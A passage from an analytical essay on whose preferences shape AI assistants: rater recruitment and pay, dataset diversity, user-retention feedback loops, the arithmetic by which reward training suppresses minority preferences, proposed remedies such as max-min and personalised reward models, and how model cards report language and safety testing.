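Companies pay much more for specialist knowledge. Pin, a recruitment firm, reports that the vendor Mercor pays family doctors $130 to $170 an hour and lawyers $110 to $130. Surge AI, another vendor, pays venture capital partners and the heads of start-ups $500 to $1,000 an hour to evaluate answers about business strategy. Even at $500, an hour with an investor costs as much as 45 hours with a Malay speaker on Outlier's top rate.

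Pay for similar expertise varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that Surge AI advertised $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, while Volga Partners advertised $24. The people who take these jobs include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

Commercial priorities are easiest to see in the preference data that specialists supply. A company is unlikely to pay $500 an hour for opinions on business strategy unless it expects customers to pay for better advice on it. Deel also lists software testers, mathematicians, chemists and doctors, which suits the coding and office work that brings in much of Anthropic's revenue. But high pay partly reflects what a doctor could earn elsewhere, and a model that has learned from doctors may give better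 medical advice to people who pay nothing.

The choice of subjects also affects who judges. According to Cunningham, women hold 55% of the psychologist roles among American AI trainers but only 26% of the mathematician roles. Men earn a median of $50 an hour and women $30, largely because they work in different specialisms. A company that moves its budget from psychology to mathematics will therefore collect fewer women's judgements, even if it doesn't intend to.

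### What raters are given to choose from

Public datasets have become much broader since 2022. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares its own dataset, Community Alignment, with two predecessors. Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness was entirely in English, and 28 people supplied most of its judgements. PRISM, from 2024, recruited 1,500 people to talk to 21 models about subjects on which people's values differ, and it recorded who made each choice. It was a large advance, but 99% of it was still in English.

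| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | 169,352 | 115 | 0% |
| PRISM, 2024 | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% |

Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose the best of four answers to each request. The researchers supplied some of the requests, and the raters wrote the others. Raters followed their own opinions, whereas commercial raters often have to apply a company's rubric. For each of 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so other researchers can study how much people disagree.

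Before collecting the data, the researchers surveyed people to find out how much their preferences varied. The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries, and each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help in talking to their mother. The answers differed along two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression. People in every country spread widely across both scales. The spread was similar across countries, so recruiting in more countries would not by itself capture it.

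The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all of the models' answers were secular and favoured self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers that put more emphasis on security. GPT-4o, which did the classifying, agreed with human labels 80% to 91% of the time, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

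This uniformity limits what raters can teach a model. Suppose somebody writes that they are struggling with a loss. A religious rater might prefer an answer that draws on faith, but if all four answers are about time and self-care, the rater can only pick the best of those. When the researchers drew four answers independently from the same model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When they instead asked the model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

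They also tested whether this improved training. They used PRISM's requests and had GPT-4o, instead of people, choose the more traditional answer. In one test, they trained a small Llama model, one of Meta's open-weight models, on these choices. Its answers were then more traditional than the original model's in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When the training used deliberately varied answers, the figure was 81%. The remedy is a short instruction that costs almost nothing, so neither fixed costs nor revenue can easily explain why earlier datasets lacked it. Their makers may not have noticed the problem.

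Most of the researchers worked at Meta, and they acknowledge no outside funder. About a third of the raters lived in India, nearly twice as many as in the United States, which one would not expect if Meta had allocated places by revenue. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. However, Meta gives this dataset away for research, and it may differ from the data the company uses to train its own assistant. The dataset's five languages are also all widely spoken.

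When the researchers used a model to draft the requests they supplied, they told it to avoid health, politics, hate speech and human rights. Raters could raise religion or politics in their own conversations, but the requests that many raters judged in common left out some of the subjects they were most likely to disagree on.

### How much the raters' backgrounds matter

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether a model turns out differently depending on who rates its training data. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 pairs of requests and answers about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings of emotional awareness were about 27% higher among conservatives than liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than white participants.

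The researchers then trained seven models on each group's ratings separately, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or white participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about five points.

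The results do not show that some groups make better raters. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored them, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, its scores for emotional awareness may match one group's standards more closely than another's. The groups that rated the original answers most generously also ended up with the lower-scoring models, perhaps because generous ratings left less for training to correct. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

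How the researchers combined the ratings made more difference than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 when a majority vote settled each disagreement. So a company could recruit a varied group of raters and then lose much of the benefit when it turns their judgements into a reward. The experiment involved two rich countries, so it provides little evidence of how a model would change if its raters came from Nigeria.

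### Users who stay and users who leave

Live users supply judgements without being hired or paid. They press a thumbs-up button, ask for another answer, or give up and close the app. Companies also pay to run A/B tests, which give two versions of an assistant to randomly chosen users and compare what the two groups do next.

An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a new version raises the share of English speakers who return the next day from 50% to 51%, but lowers it from 40% to 30% among Hausa speakers, who make up 1% of the users tested. The overall share still rises by about 0.9 points, so the company releases the new version. If it measured subscriptions instead of return visits, the Hausa speakers would probably affect the result even less.

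The amount of live feedback is not exactly proportional to revenue, though. Many business contracts bar the AI company from training on the customer's conversations, so some of the customers who pay most may contribute little. A student on the free plan who uses the assistant all day could contribute more.

Over time, live feedback can also change whose judgements are available. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when a company retrains a system on data from its current users. Badly served users are more likely to leave, so the next round of data holds fewer of them. The number of users in a group changes like this:

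users next period = users now × share who stay + new users

Suppose two groups each start with 100 users and gain 100 new ones every period. The assistant serves one group well and keeps 90% of its users from one period to the next. It serves the other badly and keeps 60%.

| Periods since launch | Well-served users | Badly served users | Badly served share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
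| 1 | 190 | 160 | 46% |
| 5 | 469 | 238 | 34% |
| 10 | 686 | 249 | 27% |
| 20 | 891 | 250 | 22% |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |

A group stops growing when it loses as many users as it gains. The well-served group loses 10% each period, which comes to 100 people once it has 1,000 users. The badly served group loses 40%, which comes to 100 people once it has 250 users. Equal numbers of people from each group try the assistant, but the well-served group eventually makes up four fifths of its users.

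So far, each group's experience has stayed the same. If the company retrains the assistant on data that is 80% from one group, the assistant may improve for that group and get worse for the other. Suppose the share of users who stay rises to 92% in the first group and falls to 50% in the second. The groups then settle at 1,250 and 200 users, and the badly served group's share of all users drops to 14%. This could happen without the company knowing which group anyone belonged to or what they paid.

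Hashimoto and colleagues proved that this can happen even when two groups start out equal in size and equally well served, if helping one group hurts the other enough. In their simplest example, one group wants the answer −1, the other wants +1, and the system gives the average of what its users want. At first it answers 0, which suits both groups equally. If a few extra people from one group happen to stay, the average moves towards them, more people in the other group leave, and the average moves further. The same could happen to an assistant whose users disagree about how blunt it should be. It is less likely to happen with Hausa grammar, because what the two groups want doesn't conflict.

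The researchers also tried the idea on an autocomplete system for tweets. They trained versions on different mixtures of African-American English and standard American English, and asked 1,000 online workers to copy out tweets using them. The workers then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system. The researchers put those answers into their model and compared ordinary training with a method that gives extra weight to the examples a system handles worst. The second method raised the share of users of African-American English who would stay from 70% to 85%, and slightly lowered it for users of standard English.

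But nobody observed real users leaving. The workers were assigned tweets in one dialect or the other, regardless of which they spoke, and the later rounds were simulated. People may keep using a poor assistant if their language has nothing better, just as radio listeners without a station of their own listened to other people's stations. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) points out that people also stay for different reasons. A loan applicant may care more about being approved than about being judged accurately. The loop also matters less when a company relies on hired raters, because it can still hire people from a group that has entirely stopped using the product.

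### Comparison websites and AI judges

On a public comparison site, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best-known site, LMArena, began as a university project. Its visitors choose to take part and mostly bring their own requests, so people who enjoy testing chatbots are likely overrepresented. AI companies have a commercial reason to please these voters, since a high ranking is good publicity. A government-run site, such as France's compar:IA, can recruit voters in a language that no company has found profitable.

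AI judges are much cheaper than human ones. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, they follow written principles. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses human disagreement. The judging model also has its own tendencies. If it shares the secular outlook that the Community Alignment researchers found in 21 models, it could favour that outlook wherever the principles leave room for interpretation.

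Cost is hardly an obstacle to using a model to label data. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) used GPT-4 to produce and label test data in 30 languages for about $77 per language. It could not do this for Hausa, Amharic, Aymara or Tamil, because even the best commercial models of the time wrote those languages badly. Current models are probably better, and for a widely spoken language the gap with English may already be small. GPT-4o classified the values in the Community Alignment survey's answers almost as accurately in Hindi as in English, although professional translators had written the Hindi versions.

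### Other reasons for a narrow pool

Academic projects also end up with narrow groups of raters, even though they have no revenue to protect. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for South-East Asia, researchers hired 50 speakers of seven languages at $18 an hour. All were students at a leading university that requires an English test for admission. The hallucination study used only bilingual people with at least a bachelor's degree, because raters had to understand English as well as their own language. Many who passed the screening test left because the work was demanding.

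Quality control narrows the pool further. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers choose raters with similar backgrounds because their judgements agree more often, which makes the reward model easier to train. This is plausible, but they assert it without surveying developers. They also say that developers usually use 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 169,352 in Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

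Community Alignment had money and a deliberate plan to recruit a varied group, but it still fell short. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men and about four in five had completed post-secondary education. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and picked out a subset of 2,215 people, which they could balance by age, gender and ethnicity but not by education. One obstacle was that every rater needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's managers had to be able to read the raters' explanations.

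Such requirements exist partly for convenience and partly for money. A vendor could hire managers who read Hindi, and would have more reason to do so if its customers expected good revenue from people who speak no English. The makeup of a rater pool can't show which motive is responsible, but a change over time might, for instance if a company started hiring Hindi-reading managers soon after its Indian revenue rose.

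## How reward training discounts minority preferences

Hiring varied raters helps a minority only if the minority's choices still affect the assistant's answers after training. In the earlier example, a user asks whether to accept a job in another city or stay near ageing parents. Answer A treats the choice as a matter of personal fulfilment, and answer B starts from what the parents need. 80% of raters choose A and 20% choose B. This split may reflect where the company hired as much as what its users want. How often the assistant gives each answer depends on two calculations.

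### From votes to scores

The reward model has to give each answer a score. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

share of raters choosing A = e^(A's score) ÷ (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even, and A's predicted share of the votes grows as its lead in score grows. Dividing A's share by B's gives e^(A's score − B's score). For an 80/20 split, this ratio is 4, so the gap between the scores must be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

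The gap depends only on how many raters preferred A, not on how much they cared. If 80% found A slightly more pleasant and 20% found it insulting, the gap would still be 1.39. Sepúlveda Coelho criticises paired comparisons for leaving out how strongly raters feel and why, and for not separating personal taste from a view of the public good.

### From scores to answers

The company then trains the assistant to give answers with high scores. If nothing else counted, the assistant would learn to give A every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this would happen even if only 51% of raters preferred A. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Training maximises

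average score − β × drift

where drift measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved (technically, the Kullback-Leibler divergence) and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

odds of A over B = starting odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

In the example, e^(score gap) is 4. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the odds at β = 1 are 4 to 1, the same as the raters' split. At β = 0.1 they are 4^10 to 1, or about a million to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

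| Raters who prefer A | A's share of answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

These figures assume that training runs to completion with an accurate reward model. Developers often stop sooner, which reduces the effect, but Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early cannot remove it because the training target is skewed. They also cite earlier opinion tests in which language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant view.

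Favouring the majority makes sense to some extent. If 80% of raters choose a correct sum over an incorrect one, nobody wants the model to give the incorrect one a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's early dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Exaggerating the majority's lead can cancel out such errors. But the data records a careless click and a considered religious objection in the same way, as a vote for the less popular answer, so training suppresses both equally.

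### The starting model's share of the blame

The result also depends on the starting model's odds. Suppose web text and demonstrations have left it favouring A by 9 to 1. At β = 1, the raters' 4 to 1 preference for A multiplies these odds to 36 to 1, and B's share falls to under 3%. If the starting model had favoured B by 9 to 1 instead, B would still win at β = 1, with 69% of answers, but at β = 0.1 A would win by more than 100,000 to 1.

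The strength of the penalty for departing from the pretrained model helps to separate commercial causes from scarce text. A strong penalty passes imbalances in the training text on to the assistant. With the weak penalties that Slocum and colleagues describe, the assistant usually adopts the majority preference among raters chosen by the company.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the assistant virtually disregards the minority's preference. It can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, multiplying that by any odds still gives zero. Xiao and colleagues examined pairs of answers from two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting models often put nearly all the probability on one answer, while the reward models were much more evenly divided.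 Some of this imbalance may come from the length of the answers rather than the opinions in them. A model builds an answer token by token and multiplies the probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one.

### Adding revenue weights

Now suppose that each rating from the minority counts a tenth as much as one from the majority, because the people it represents each bring in a tenth as much revenue. The minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 2.4% (2 parts out of 82). At β = 1, the odds rise from 4:1 to 40:1.

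No laboratory is known to weight ratings by revenue, but a company could unintentionally get a similar result by drawing its training requests and thumbs-up ratings mainly from paying customers. If only the requests came mainly from paying customers, the effect would be weaker. Hired raters would still judge the answers, so the main change would be in which questions the reward model was trained on.

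Revenue weights may make little practical difference to a group that is already outvoted. At β = 0.1, they raise the odds against answer B from a million to one to about ten million billion to one, and no user would notice. The weights matter most when they change which side is larger. In the invented assistant from earlier, the mostly free group made up 90% of users but brought in only 18% of revenue. Suppose everyone in that group wants one answer and everyone in the paying group wants another. The mostly free group's answer leads by 9 to 1 under headcount weights, but the paying group's answer leads by about 4.4 to 1 under revenue weights. In both cases, at β = 0.1, the assistant gives the leading answer practically every time.

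Without such weights, averaging need not disadvantage poorer people. Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, simulated 5,000 American "villagers" with different incomes, schooling and personalities, and collected 50,000 preferences about replies to everyday worries. They trained a Llama model on all the preferences together using direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model but aims at the same solution. Income had no significant effect on how much a villager benefited. More educated villagers gained more, but each additional level of education added only 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The subject of the worry had a far larger effect, and replies about social problems improved by 0.075 less than replies about money and work. Llama models also generated and judged the data, so the results may reflect Llama's behaviour more than Americans' preferences.

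### Why one reward cannot fit everyone

A single reward model trained on several groups learns an average of their preferences, weighted by how much of the feedback each group supplied. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that this has an unavoidable cost. They compared an assistant trained on the shared reward with one trained for a single group, and scored both by that group's own preferences. The shared assistant's shortfall is at least

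a constant × the group's distinctiveness × (1 − the group's share of the feedback)

Distinctiveness here is how much further the group's preferences are from another group's than anyone else's are. The constant depends on β and on technical features of the models. The paper calls this an impossibility result, although the minimum loss can be small if the groups nearly agree. Cutting a group's share of the feedback from 20% to 2.4% raises the guaranteed minimum loss by 22%, though the actual loss could rise by more.

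An experiment with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, shows that a minority's preference can go unmet even when nobody objects to it. The model wrote film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A review can be both, and the majority cared little about length. Yet training on a single reward produced reviews that were positive but long.

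Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 play users with opposing tastes, and varied how many belonged to each group. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted which of two answers a user would prefer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
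| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the loss occurred when the group shrank from half of the users to a third. Shrinking it further, to one in eleven, added only seven points to the loss. This fits the arithmetic above, where whether a group is outvoted matters more than by how much.

When groups of users have conflicting tastes, a single reward model can serve some worse than others, even if the groups are equal in size. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. With 971 comparisons, a single reward model agreed with the raters only 46.9% of the time overall. Its accuracy was 56.2% for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst. Gopinadh and colleagues call this a failure of procedural fairness, meaning that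 the training method disadvantages a group before anyone examines the answers.

They then sorted the comparisons into three clusters by their content and trained a reward model on each. Overall accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6. All three groups gained, including the one the single model had served best. However, the reward models were very simple, the raters were programs, and nobody trained an assistant on the results.

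### Keeping a minority's answers in the mix

One remedy is to change the penalty so that the assistant's answers match the raters' split. Xiao and colleagues replaced the drift penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory produces an exact match. In practice, the bonus also rewarded gibberish, and one model replied to a user by repeating the word "thank". They therefore restricted the bonus to answers that were reasonably probable under the starting model. At β = 0.1, this reduced the mismatch between the assistant and the reward model by 13% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But the restricted bonus doesn't protect a minority whose preferred answers are improbable under the starting model.

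Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty into two parts, one for staying close to the starting model and one for keeping answers varied. A developer can then increase variety without tying the assistant more tightly to the starting model. In theory, their method can match the raters' split exactly, but they got the best results with a setting between exact matching and ordinary training, because too much variety lowered quality.

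Matching the split doesn't serve the minority well. If the assistant chooses between A and B at random in a 4 to 1 ratio, a user who wants B gets A four times out of five. The table shows how often users would get the answer they want under different rules, assuming the two groups want opposite things and care equally.

| Rule | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
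| Match the raters' split | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Give each answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each user the answer their group prefers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer can help the minority here only by disappointing more people overall. To do better, it needs information about who is asking, or an answer that both groups can accept.

Acceptable compromises may be more common than paired comparisons suggest. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 participants in Malaysia which answers they found acceptable. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 requests, and for 79% of the requests, a majority accepted more than one answer. Training on a single preferred answer would discard the others, even if one of them suited the minority better. The study is small, but asking raters which answers they can accept takes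 little more work than asking which they like best.

### Max-min and its relatives

Under the max-min rule, the assistant in the example would give each answer half the time. The rule comes from egalitarian social choice theory and rates an assistant by how well it serves its worst-served group. Chakraborty and colleagues' version first groups users by repeatedly assigning each one to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each model on its assigned users. Then, at each training step, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the assistant to raise that reward, regardless of the group's size or the revenue it brings in.

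In the film-review experiment, max-min produced reviews that were both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested it on three pairs of simulated groups, using Tulu2-7B, an open-weight model. They had GPT-4 judge, by the minority's tastes, how often the trained assistant's answers were better than the original model's. An assistant trained on a single reward, with ten majority users for each minority user, won 45% to 46% of the time. One trained with max-min won 56% to 60%, and did at least as well for the majority. But the max-min training used equal numbers from both groups, and an assistant trained on a single reward with equal numbers won 52% to 54%, so balancing the data accounted for a good part of the improvement. With only 50 test requests, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

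Concentrating on one group at a time means that each step ignores what the other groups' feedback could teach. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) instead gives every group some weight, but more to groups with lower past scores. For example, two groups with past scores of 0.8 and 0.7 would get weights of about 27% and 73%. The groups keep their preference data private and send only scores to the central server.

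The experiments used three small open-weight models, trained to predict how people in different countries, and in different American demographic groups, answer opinion surveys. The adaptive weights improved the score of the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with a plain average of the groups. They also usually beat max-min on the overall average, although the smallest model did better with max-min on one of the American tests. The surveys were multiple-choice, and another model filled in answers that some groups had never given, so the results don't establish whether the method works on the long, open-ended replies that people want from an assistant.

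### Reward models for countries and individuals

If a company knows which group a user belongs to, it doesn't need one compromise for everyone. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses PRISM's ratings to build separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It starts from an existing general-purpose reward model and discards the comparisons on which that model already agrees with a country's raters, leaving between a third and a half of the data. It then gives less weight to comparisons where the disagreement is large, on the theory that these are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views.

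The best version predicted 63.4% of the countries' preferences on average, compared with 58.6% for the general model. Training on all of a country's data achieved 62.1%, so the filtering and weighting added little accuracy, but they reduced the amount of data needed. In one version, Mexico gained the most over training on all the data, at nearly seven points, while South Africa lost about a point.

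The best version did worse on comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, siding with the country only 29% of the time. Training on the disagreements without reducing any weights raised this to 63%, but overall accuracy fell to 47%. Oh and colleagues regard a very high score on these comparisons as a possible sign of bias. Their idea of balance reduces the influence of the preferences that most distinguish a country from the mainstream, which is a milder form of the discounting that separate models are meant to avoid.

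Countries are crude groups because people within them disagree so much. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training for an average user produces an assistant that fully suits nobody. To personalise a model, a company could store a compact numerical profile of each user, train a small add-on to the model for each user, or include a user's history with every request. Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15% to 30% on one benchmark.

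Reward models are still poor at judging individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested them on requests about art, lifestyle and society. The best of three sizes of InternLM2 chose the answer that suited the user between 66% and 75% of the time, depending on the subject. A version with nearly three times as many parameters did worse on all three subjects. A judge given each user's preferences was nearly perfect, so the task is possible in principle.

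The remedies differ in what a company must know and what it must pay for.

| Remedy | What the company must know | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the raters' split | Nothing about individual users | A change to the training method | Minority users still mostly get the majority's answer |
| Max-min or adaptive weights | Which raters have similar tastes | A way to score answers for each group | Everyone still shares one assistant |
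| Separate reward models | Each rater's group, and each user's | Enough comparisons from every group, and separate versions to maintain | People differ within groups |
| Describing the group in the prompt | Each user's group | Almost nothing | Small gains on opinion surveys, according to Srewa and colleagues |
| Personal reward models | Each user's past choices | Storage and computing for each user | Little to go on for new or occasional users |

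A company can sometimes identify users with minority preferences without asking about their race or religion. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, sorted people in emotional-support conversations by which of two models better predicted their dialogue. They gave each group its own starting model, so that the penalty for drifting from that model would not pull everyone towards the majority. They counted people as the minority if no more than 60% of their ratings were high, and this group accounted for 18.6% of conversations. The minority gave high ratings to 44% of replies that addressed their feelings but only 33% of those that offered information or suggestions. The majority gave high ratings to 94% and 91% of these replies, respectively. A company looking at the average would see little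 reason to change its approach.

Separate reward models bring back fixed costs. At the earlier estimate of $75,000 for 50,000 comparisons, a company would spend $7.5 million on comparisons for a hundred groups before it trained or tested anything. Personal models avoid the need to define groups, but the three main families described in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) all depend on a user's past feedback. Someone who shares a phone, or reaches the free plan's limit after a few questions, supplies much less feedback than someone who uses an assistant all day at work. Personalisation may help companies keep customers, but its benefits could go first to the people who already use the product most.

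### Preferences that an assistant should not follow

Some preferences do not deserve more influence. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that faithfully representing the world's values would mean endorsing a good deal of cruelty and corruption. They cite surveys in which about 30% of adults worldwide say that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents say that taking a bribe is never justifiable. This objection applies especially to max-min, which would give a group that approves of wife-beating the same claim on the assistant as any other group.

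Yet favouring the majority is a poor way to exclude harmful views. It suppresses preferences because they are uncommon among the raters, and a wish for short answers can be as uncommon as a wish for violent ones. Several of Kazeev and Phan's examples are majority views in the countries concerned, so an assistant trained on an average of local ratings would reproduce them. Oh and colleagues likewise say that their weights measure disagreement with the mainstream, not harmfulness.

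Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no group's preferences can override. The assistant should be competent, accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Beyond that, they want it to adapt to different groups, both in conventions such as formality and in choices between values such as individual freedom and family duty. They say advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age is incompetent. On their view, the rater who preferred answer B has a legitimate claim. Gârbacea takes a similar position, and would personalise assistants only within safety limits that apply to everyone.

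The hard part is deciding what belongs in the floor. Kazeev and Phan deny that theirs is merely Western, because each part can be tested against something other than public opinion. For example, a claim can be checked against the facts, and advice can be judged by its results. This works well for bribery but less well for same-sex relationships, which, by their count, are still a crime in 67 countries. They say that the rule of law means predictable rules, not obedience to every statute. The accuracy principle would also stop an assistant from calling homosexuality a disease. But neither principle settles whether the assistant should help a same-sex couple plan a wedding that their neighbours think immoral, so somebody at the company has to decide.

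Leaving the decision to the ratings would be no more democratic, because the assistant would follow, in Kazeev and Phan's words, "whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to sample". A written minimum standard is also subject to commercial pressure. Kazeev and Phan concede that users will abandon an assistant that scolds them for requesting a sales pitch, and that companies must enforce honesty with this in mind. They want companies to publish the standard, let affected communities challenge it, and check that locally adapted answers meet it for every cultural group. Companies can check this only for the groups and languages they test.

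## Which users and languages are tested before release

A test affects a company's spending most when a bad result can delay a launch. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. A team whose model scores poorly has to fix the fault or argue that it can wait. If nobody has tested the model in Hausa, the team has no poor Hausa score to address, and its engineers will probably spend the last weeks before the launch on something else.

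OpenAI's work on teenagers fits this account. OpenAI first published dedicated tests of behaviour towards users under 18 in August 2026, with an update to its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, describes new protections for teenagers in the model's post-training. Astra beat its predecessor in all six categories tested, which include eating disorders and sexual content. Public worry about children and chatbots gave OpenAI a reason for both the tests and the training, so the tests may not have prompted the training, but they let OpenAI check whether it had worked. Teenagers don't buy much business software, so revenue is an unlikely reason for singling them out.

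Tests of a model's hacking ability can lead a developer to pause work on it. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under OpenAI's rules, which required safeguards at that level even for use inside the company. OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever those safeguards were not yet in place.

Google, by contrast, released a model despite a worse safety result across languages. Google DeepMind's September model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), reports that the model did 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor on an automated multilingual safety test. Google called this a slight regression. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and judged that nearly all of them were false alarms or not egregious. The card mentions launch thresholds for child safety, but none for languages.

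### What the companies report

Languages appear mostly in tests of capability, which measure how well a model answers questions or completes tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes three such tests. A list of its results posted by a reader on the forum Hacker News gives 93.2% on Global MMLU, 92.9% on MILU, which covers Indian languages, and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which uses questions from local exams. In late 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models for classifying harmful content, on exam questions in 14 languages. At about the same time, it introduced IndQA, a test of reasoning and cultural understanding in 12 Indian languages.

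Safety results give less detail about language. xAI (2026), which makes the Grok assistant, lists languages in its test of harmful requests, including English, Spanish and Chinese, but Google's card doesn't name any. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on safe answers, health advice and factual errors have no breakdown by language or country.

| Document | What the test measures | Languages or users covered |
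|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Capability | Three sets of languages, one of them Indian |
| OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard | Capability | 14 languages |
| OpenAI's IndQA | Capability, including cultural knowledge | 12 Indian languages |
| OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra | Safety | Users under 18 |
| Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Safety | "Multiple languages" |
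| xAI's card for Grok 4.20 | Safety | English, Spanish, Chinese and others |

The Gemini 3.8 Flash model card includes no bias tests, which would compare how the model treats different groups. Google scores the model's tone on sensitive topics but gives one figure for everybody. OpenAI's image tests for GPT-6 Astra include a hate category, which measures whether the model responds safely to hateful requests, but a model could pass that test and still give worse career advice to people with Muslim names.

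Google's model cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* all have the same single line for languages. Each figure is a change in percentage points from the previous model.

| Model, 2026 | General text safety | Safety in multiple languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May | 3.9 better | 2.6 better |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July | 1.35 better | 5.45 better |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | 1.17 worse | Less than 1 better |
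| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September | 0.4 better | 5.4 worse |

The decline in September was almost as large as the improvement in July. Google revises its tests between models, so the changes in the column can't be reliably added together. General text safety hardly changed in September, so a company that looked only at that score would have missed the decline.

Nobody outside Google can work out which users were affected. If Google tested ten languages and weighted them equally, a decline of 5.4 points could mean that every language got 5.4 points worse, or that one got 54 points worse and the other nine stayed the same. The card also leaves out the starting level, and a rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 6.4% is a different problem from a rise from 40% to 45.4%.

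### Supported languages and launch announcements

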